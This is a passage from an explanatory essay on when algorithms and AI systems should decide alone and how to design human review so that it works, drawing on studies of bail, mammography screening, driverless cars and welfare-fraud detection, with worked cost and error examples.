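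Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) reports that John Whyte, the American Medical Association's chief executive, responded to the essay by asking whether patients with chest pain really want an LLM to treat them. That question is about preferences, which many patients might change if the AI saved more lives. *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"* contains a better objection. Ranji, who also worked on NOHARM, points out that most of this research scores diagnoses and plans, often for simulated patients, and that hospitals know from long experience that better scores of this kind don't always make patients healthier. In a randomized trial in Kenyan clinics, an AI assistant improved the records of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failures. Clinicians still made the decisions, so the trial provides little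 evidence about AI alone, but it is a reason not to assume that higher scores mean fewer deaths.

One compromise is to let AI handle some patients and people handle the rest. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar about a study of 227 radiologists. The AI outperformed 78% of them on one measure, yet giving them its advice did not improve their accuracy on average, because they gave the advice too little weight. He proposed letting the AI read the scans it is confident about and leaving the rest to radiologists. This works only if the AI's confidence predicts its accuracy well, which a hospital would have to test on its own patients.

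### Cars without drivers

Removing the driver entirely can solve a problem that partial automation leaves in place. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel of Uber's test car with almost nothing to do, and people are bad at staying alert in that position. A car with no driver doesn't depend on anyone doing so.

Kusano and colleagues (2025) compared the crash rates of Waymo's driverless taxis with estimates for human drivers on similar streets in the same areas. Their peer-reviewed study in *Traffic Injury Prevention* covered 56.7 million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. Waymo, Google's sister company, funded the study and employed the researchers. The taxis had about 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians.

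The choice of benchmark is unlikely to explain differences this large. But the benchmark is average human driving, which includes drunk drivers and old cars. A sober driver in a new car with automatic emergency braking would be harder to beat, and is the right comparison for someone choosing between buying such a car and taking a taxi. The distance is also too short to compare deaths, since human drivers would have had fewer than one over the same distance at the American average of roughly 1.3 per 100 million miles. And Waymo has not removed people completely, since remote staff can advise a car when its software can't determine how to proceed.

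### From "more accurate" to "should decide alone"

Even if a machine is more accurate than people on average, letting it decide alone may be wrong, because the average doesn't show how the errors are distributed, what counts as an error or whether the advantage will last.

A fault in a program can recur in every case it handles. If officials make 100,000 welfare decisions a year and get 5% wrong, they make about 5,000 errors. A program might get 1% wrong in a normal year but have a one-in-50 chance each year of a fault that makes half its decisions wrong. It would average 1,980 errors a year, far fewer than the officials, but in a bad year it would make 50,000. A tribunal that can hear 5,000 appeals a year would need ten years to hear appeals against them all. An agency can reduce this risk by trying each update on a few cases first and keeping staff who can take over.

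Shared errors can also shut the same person out everywhere. If ten employers each have a 30% chance of wrongly rejecting a good applicant, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject her is about six in a million. If all ten use the same program, with the same error rate, the chance is 30%. *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (Creel and Hellman, 2022) argues that arbitrary algorithms are morally wrong at scale because they exclude people in this way. Human employers also share prejudices, so their mistakes are never fully independent, and a common program could be an improvement for some applicants.

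An algorithm can also accurately predict the wrong thing. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a program that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. It used predicted medical costs to estimate how ill people were, and it predicted those costs well. But hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the program gave Black patients lower scores. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of patients selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. The bail algorithm has a similar weakness, because it predicts missed hearings and a judge may care more about violence. Kleinberg and colleagues tried other outcomes, including violent crime, and still found gains. But they measured crime by arrests, which are only evidence of crime and depend partly on where the police patrol.

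Algorithms can also become outdated when conditions change. Fishbane, Ouss and Shah (2020) found that text-message reminders cut missed court dates by 21% among New Yorkers facing minor charges. An algorithm trained before a court began sending them would overestimate how many defendants will miss court. It would also never suggest sending reminders, since it only predicts who will miss a hearing. People miss changes too, but a judge who hears about the reminders can take them into account right away.

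These objections are reasons to test for shared faults, argue about the target in public and keep checking the results, but they are not a general case for human decisions. A machine that passes may still be better than the people it replaces. An objection that holds even after a perfect test must rest on something other than errors.

### Is there a right to a human decision?

One possible reason to keep people in decisions is that those affected have a claim to a reason and a hearing from another person. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq considered several grounds for such a right and concluded that none of them justifies it in general. He noted that machines are sometimes more accurate. Many human decisions give the people affected little chance to take part, and an agency can collect their evidence whether a person or a machine decides. The reasons humans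 give are often vague or made up afterwards. Humans also judge people as members of a group, as when a judge thinks that jobless defendants tend to run away. Huq would instead give people an enforceable right to a "well-calibrated" machine decision, through which courts could address unfair procedure, discrimination and invasions of privacy.

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson defended a rival view a year earlier in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019). They argue that in a democracy, people who judge others should be open to judgement too. A juror can imagine being the defendant because she could be one, but a machine never could be, however good its verdicts are. *The Impoverished Publicness of Algorithmic Decision Making* similarly frames the wider debate as a challenge to the legal principles that bring democracy into people's daily lives.

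This argument explains why many people would object to a machine that convicts defendants, even if it never convicted an innocent one. It fits a jury better than a bail judge, who is very unlikely to be arrested and held because she can't afford bail. Its defenders also need to acknowledge that, if Kleinberg and colleagues are right, keeping human judges would mean that some defendants spend months in jail when the algorithm would have released them.

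*The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) defends a right to challenge automated decisions, which avoids much of this problem. Huq's reply about hearings is too quick, because a claimant may have a payslip that no program collected, and somebody has to be able to accept it and change the result. Most people with a Robodebt had nobody who could do this. This is a reason to have a person who can reconsider decisions, but it doesn't require a person to make every decision in the first place. An agency could let a program approve claims alone and require an official to hear anyone it would refuse. The official would do harm if she overrode the program as badly as most of the bail judges did, so she should have to name the new fact that justifies the change.

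### Which tasks suit which

The evidence favours removing people from some tasks and keeping them in others:

| Feature of the task | Favours removal | Favours a human decision |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer | Becomes clear soon, and few people dispute it | Depends on contested values, or never becomes known |
| Information | The machine has nearly all of it | People can find out things that the machine can't |
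| Time | Too short for a person to think | Long enough to investigate |
| Conditions | Stable, or tested continually | New or changing |
| Pattern of errors | Scattered, and easy to correct | One fault could harm many people before anyone notices |
| Who is better alone | The machine, in tests on the same kind of case | People, or nobody has tested it |
| What the affected person wants | A good result | Also a hearing, or an answer from someone accountable |

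Emergency braking has nearly all the features in the middle column, and convicting someone of a crime has most of those in the right column. The table doesn't include how serious a decision is, because that can be a reason either to keep people involved or to take them out. A wrong cancer diagnosis can kill, which is a reason to want a second opinion, but also a reason to want the more accurate diagnosis, whether a person or an AI system makes it.

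Bail decisions involve both prediction and value judgment. Judges must predict whether a defendant will come to court, which can be checked later, and most of the judges in the mid-Atlantic city would have done better to leave that prediction to the algorithm. Legislators can decide in public how high the risk of a missed hearing must be to justify jailing someone who hasn't been convicted, which is a question of values. A judge could then hear the defendants whom the algorithm would jail and ask about facts missing from its data, such as whether a man has just found a place in drug treatment or has a sister who will drive him to court.

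## Design that allows for human limits

If a judge hears only the cases in which an algorithm recommends jail, the judge has fewer cases and more time for each. Employers can likewise arrange other work to stay within what people can do. Such measures all take time or money. Some help reviewers find errors, and others protect the people whose cases reviewers still get wrong.

### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

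One remedy for automation bias is to have reviewers record their own view before they see the machine's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and two similar measures in *To Trust or to Think*. They called all three "cognitive forcing functions", a term from medicine for devices such as checklists that interrupt a snap judgement.

Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI suggested a swap and explained it, but on a quarter of the questions it missed that ingredient. Some participants saw the suggestion immediately. Others had to answer the question, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw it.

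| Share who picked the right ingredient to replace | When the AI was wrong | On all questions |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 42% |
| Suggestion shown at once | 8% | 56% |
| One of the three forcing measures | 27% | 57% |

When the AI was wrong, 64% of people who saw its suggestion immediately chose the wrong ingredient it suggested, compared with 48% of those with a forcing measure. Yet accuracy over all the questions hardly changed, so people with a forcing measure must have done a little worse when the AI was right, at about 67% instead of 72%. On these figures, forcing raises accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about a fifth of the time. That threshold is rough, and it would be lower where following a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one. The three measures worked about equally well, so the experiment doesn't show that judging first is better than the other two.

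Participants rated the forcing versions as more complex. Across all the versions with AI, the more people liked and trusted one, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong. A manager who lets staff choose their own software may therefore get the version with which they are most likely to miss the AI's errors. But *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much disruption can itself lower performance.

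Support for judging first is mixed in newer trials. In the trial with 70 doctors described earlier, those who formed their own view first scored slightly lower than those who saw the AI's answer first. That fits the arithmetic above, since the AI was good. In favor of judging first, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people with AI advice declined to answer about 16 percentage points less often, and that higher stakes made no clear difference. A reviewer who writes "I don't know" before seeing the advice at least leaves a record that the case was doubtful.

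The official at the welfare agency can't judge a file before learning the program's answer, because she sees only files that the program flagged. To make this possible, the agency would have to mix in files that the program had passed, without telling her which were which. Reviewing the extra files would take some of her time, but it would also let her find fraud that the program missed.

### Planting known errors

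People miss things they rarely see. Airports deal with this by adding stored X-ray images of guns and bombs to images of real bags and telling screeners when they have found a fake. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport caught an average of 88% of the fakes. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they go back to work.

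Planted errors also seem to improve attention directly. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for a letter T among Ls, and only 10% of the pictures contained a T. When the researchers mixed 50 extra pictures containing a T into the 250 real ones and gave feedback on the extra pictures, the students found more of the real Ts, and false alarms stayed rare. Several other remedies had failed in earlier research, including filming people and making them wait before responding.

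However, when students searched for both Ts and Os, planting one letter did little to help them find the other. An agency that plants only forged payslips may likewise make officials better at spotting those but no better at noticing a wrong date of birth. Planted cases also need to be realistic. Screeners told Riz à Porta's team that about a third of the airport's fakes had visible flaws or showed something no attacker would do, such as leaving a gun on top of a small purse. A screener who learns to recognise bad fakes can get a high score without getting better at finding guns. A welfare agency could avoid this by planting disguised versions of real cases that claimants had won on appeal.

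If the agency planted two such files a day, a measured catch rate of 60% would be accurate to within about 15 percentage points after a month of 20 working days, and to within about four after a year. Asking the official to rate herself would be a poor substitute. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent felt confident while missing defects. But two files a day would probably do little to keep her attentive, since one picture in six was a plant in Becker's first experiment.

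The agency must also count the official's needless objections, because she could catch every planted error by rejecting every flag. And it has to decide how to use the scores. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that missing a planted error could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining, but they warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance that employers could use for other purposes.

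AI companies have been slower than airports to test whether their staff catch planted problems. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes planting flaws in the work of the companies' AI agents and counting how many get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. It found no published test of this kind for the reviewers.

### Sending people the cases that need them

Reviewers can also do better if they have fewer cases and each one is more likely to contain a problem. The best evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with more than 105,000 women. Normally, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the trial's AI group, a program scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, one radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The program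 also helped the radiologists detect suspicious findings.

If a share s of the mammograms gets a second reader, this rule saves

(1 − s) / 2

of the readings. With s at 10% the saving is 45%, and the trial achieved 44.2%, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. They reported on interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between a clear screening and the next one. The counts below are from Telegraph India's *AI-supported mammography more effective than standard screening*.

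| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The Telegraph's headline claims slightly more than the trial showed. Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers aimed to rule out a 20% increase, and narrowly did. So fewer readings did not make screening much worse by this measure, and may have made it better.

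The extra cancers found at screening are harder to interpret. The AI group had 76 more of them but only 11 fewer interval cancers. If all 76 would otherwise have caused symptoms within two years, the drop in interval cancers should have been much closer to 76. Some would probably have come to light later, and finding those early may have helped. Others might never have caused harm. Finding more cancers of either kind also raises the share of cancers found at screening. Only longer follow-up can show how many women benefited.

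In MASAI, at least one radiologist still read every mammogram, which was probably important. In Norwegian data, the program version used in MASAI gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening but only 45% of interval cancers. A rule that sent radiologists only the top-scoring mammograms would have left the remaining cancers to the program. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a retrospective study in which triage could have cut reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. Going from two readers per mammogram to one saves at most 50%, so a 70% saving means that nobody reads some of the mammograms.

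Having people review only selected cases saves more work when the system's confidence is lower on the cases it gets wrong, which accuracy alone doesn't measure. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's output and 29.6% of the other's. At 1,000 cases a day, that is a difference of 96 reviews. An agency also needs to have people check a random sample of the remaining cases, or it won't learn about the errors the system makes with high confidence.

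### Limits on workload

Capping the number of cases gives overseers the time that every other measure requires. Gaube and colleagues list too little viewing time as one thing that stops overseers from detecting problems. In the workshops behind *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, participants had 20 minutes to check 82 test answers that an AI had graded, or under 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating.

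The right cap on files per day depends on the work. A radiologist reads a screening mammogram in 30 to 60 seconds, according to *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, so 96 seconds would be generous for her but far too little for a welfare official who may have to phone an employer. To set the cap, the agency can plant errors in the files, vary the number of files per day, and see where the share of errors caught starts to fall.

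Rest and rotation address fading attention. Mackworth's volunteers recovered after half an hour off, and Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks, shifts, and moving people between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. These recommendations sensibly extend laboratory findings, but there is much less evidence about how well they work in an office over several years. Rotation also requires training more people for each job.

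A cap needs a rule for the cases above it. If an official may examine 42 files and 300 arrive, somebody has to decide what happens to the other 258. Without a rule, either the files pile up and her manager is tempted to raise the cap, or the program's output takes effect by default.

### Practice without the machine

Pilots and nuclear operators have to practise, which guards against the loss of skill that may follow years of relying on a machine. Gan and Gan (2026) describe the American rules in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*. A reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter to keep an active licence, and an operator who falls short must work 40 hours under supervision before returning. An airline pilot must have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. In a study of 126 airline pilots, recent practice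 was a better predictor of how well they flew a manual approach than total flying experience was.

Gan and Gan also show why an organisation may let skills decay even if its managers are paying attention. A better automated checker makes human skill less useful while the checker works, so the organisation has less reason to pay for practice. They illustrate this with a mathematical model whose numbers they chose themselves:

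| Share of errors detected | Least informative checker | Most informative checker |
|---|---|---|
| While the checker works | 86.8% | 99.3% |
| When the checker first fails | 75.0% | 21.5% |

In the second column, the organisation has stopped routine practice because it is no longer worthwhile. It can start retraining when the checker fails, but that takes time. If people lose 10% of their skill each period and training takes four periods to have an effect, the organisation has to start with about 1.37 times the skill it needs. An agency that needs at least ten investigators' worth of skill would have to start with about fourteen investigators.

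In the model, keeping enough skill to detect half of all errors during a failure adds about 15% to costs with the best checker. A cheaper stopgap is to let reviewers wrongly flag 20% of good cases instead of 5%, which raises detection at the moment of failure from 21.5% to 50.6%. A welfare agency could do this during an outage by delaying more payments for a second look, although some claimants would wait for money they are owed.

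### Explanations that a person can check

Explanations may not help reviewers catch more of an AI's errors, though many designers hope they will. In Buçinca's experiment, every AI suggestion came with an explanation. When the suggestion was wrong, people who saw the suggestion and explanation at once picked the right ingredient only 8% of the time. Buçinca and colleagues think people seldom study each explanation and instead take its presence as a sign that the AI is competent, which can make them rely on it more.

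This is tempting when checking an explanation takes as much work as deciding the case. Suppose the fraud program's explanation is that a claimant's income pattern resembles that of 400 past offenders. The official can't examine 400 old files, so she can only believe the explanation or ignore it. If the program instead shows the payslips beside the fortnightly earnings it assumed, she can see in a minute that it has spread six months' wages over a year.

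*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people who trusted an AI more tended to make more use of its explanations and less use of the underlying evidence. The correlations were modest, and distrust may have led people to check the evidence, rather than the reverse. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". Showing evidence may therefore do little for a reviewer who already trusts the program, unless the task requires her to use that evidence. The official could be required to enter the earnings from the payslips herself before approving a flag, which would take perhaps two minutes per file.

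### Protecting people from the errors that remain

Even a reviewer who catches 90% of errors lets the rest through. The people those errors affect are often the least able to repair the damage, so a careful agency also makes its mistakes easier to recover from.

The agency can write to a claimant four weeks before it stops her payment, which gives her time to find a payslip or ask for help. At $200 a week, it pays each fraudster $800 during the delay, so the cost of protecting each innocent person depends on how often the flags are right. If 10% of flags are wrong, the agency pays nine fraudsters a total of $7,200 for every innocent person it protects, though it may recover some of this later. If 91% are wrong, as in the earlier example of a good detector looking for rare fraud, it pays fraudsters about $80 for every innocent person it protects.

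Decisions should also be reversible in their effects on the person, not just in the accounts. If a claimant loses her flat because her benefits were wrongly stopped, refunding a month's rent doesn't get it back. An agency that suspects an overpayment can wait until it has proved its case and then recover the money in small instalments, so that she still has enough to live on if the agency turns out to be wrong. A decision that can't be undone, such as one that leads to an eviction, needs stronger evidence beforehand.

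An appeal should take as few steps as possible. If 80% of people complete each step, as assumed earlier, cutting an appeal from five steps to two would raise the share who finish from about 33% to 64%. The letter could show how the agency calculated the debt and give a telephone number, and the person who answers could have the power to cancel the debt. When an appeal succeeds, the agency should also check other files for the same fault, because Robodebt's tribunal rulings mostly helped only the people who had brought the cases.

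Finally, the agency can carry the burden of proof. A flag would then justify an enquiry, but an official would need other evidence before stopping a payment. A claimant's silence would not count as an admission, although it did in Michigan. The agency could still ask claimants for facts that only they know, but it would first use its own power to get records from employers. Some fraudsters would keep their money because nobody could prove what they did. Criminal courts accept that some guilty people will go free in order to protect innocent defendants, although losing a benefit is usually less serious than going to prison and may justify a lower standard of proof.

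### The welfare agency again

Suppose that a proper look at a flagged file takes ten minutes on average, which is modest beside the hour that a full investigation takes. In a seven-hour working day, one official can examine

7 × 60 / 10 = 42

files. The agency gave her 300. It can hire more officials, have the program flag fewer claims, or rule that a flag has no effect until somebody has examined it.

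The table compares these choices using made-up figures. In every row, 10% of flags are wrong. An official with 96 seconds catches 30% of the wrong flags, and one with ten minutes catches 80%. Appeals correct 20% of the wrong flags that officials miss, or 60% if the appeal is simpler. For simplicity, officials never drop a correct flag.

| Arrangement | Officials | Correct flags acted on per day | Wrong decisions that stand per day |
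|---|---|---|---|
| One official approves all 300 | 1 | 270 | 16.8 |
| She examines 42, and the program acts alone on the other 258 | 1 | 270 | 10.7 |
| Officials examine all 300 | 8 | 270 | 2.4 |
| She examines 42, and nothing happens to the others | 1 | 38 | 0.3 |

In the second row, nearly all the uncorrected errors come from files the official never opens. This problem is easy to miss, because she does her job well and the agency can truthfully say it has given her enough time.

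To choose between the last two rows, the agency must decide how much fraud is worth finding. If it keeps one official, it should give her the 42 strongest flags, or those that involve the most money, plus a few chosen at random to test whether the program ranks them well. If it hires more, it needs nine officials instead of eight, because the other measures, two planted files a day and one day in ten of work without the program, leave each official about 36 real flags a day on average.

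### When the safeguards use up the savings

A manager may object that hiring eight more people defeats the purpose of buying software, and that if every safeguard adds time, the agency might as well have kept its old system.

AI sometimes does reduce the work people have to do. In breast screening, the AI-supported method in MASAI needed far fewer readings than the standard method. Other designs reduce work at one step but add some at another. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* found that replacing the second radiologist with AI would halve the readings done by people, but increase the number of cases that needed a further decision by 142% at one centre and 22% at another. Total reading time would still fall by an estimated 36% and 44%, assuming that settling such a case takes five times as long as a reading. The effect on a whole department can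 be smaller, because radiologists have other work. In Norway, halving screen reading would have only a low to moderate effect on their total workload.

For the welfare agency, the answer depends on whose costs count. Suppose that an official costs $300 a day, a correct flag saves $100, and a wrong decision that stands does $5,000 worth of harm to a claimant. Using the earlier catch and appeal rates, the average flagged file comes out like this:

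| | One official | Nine officials |
|---|---|---|
| Saved by correct flags | $90 | $90 |
| Cost of officials | $1 | $9 |
| What the agency sees in its budget | +$89 | +$81 |
| Harm to claimants | $280 | $40 |
| Overall | −$191 | +$41 |

The manager is right that the extra staff make the program less profitable for the agency. But saving $8 per file would cost claimants $240, which doesn't appear in his accounts. People can dispute the dollar value of losing a home, but with these figures the nine officials remain the better choice unless the harm is below about $170.

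The objection becomes an argument against deployment when a program saves no more than its checks cost. If only 9% of flags are right, the average flagged file saves $9, which is what it costs to examine. Such a program looks profitable only while nobody examines its flags, so the agency shouldn't use it to stop payments. The agency should still compare the program with picking files by hand, and if neither method pays for itself, it may do better to put less effort into looking for this kind of fraud.

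A car's automatic emergency brake is useful because it acts before the driver can, so waiting for the driver's approval would defeat its purpose. The designer has to show that the brake is reliable enough to act alone. If she can't, an approval button won't make it safe, and she should leave the automatic brake out until she can.
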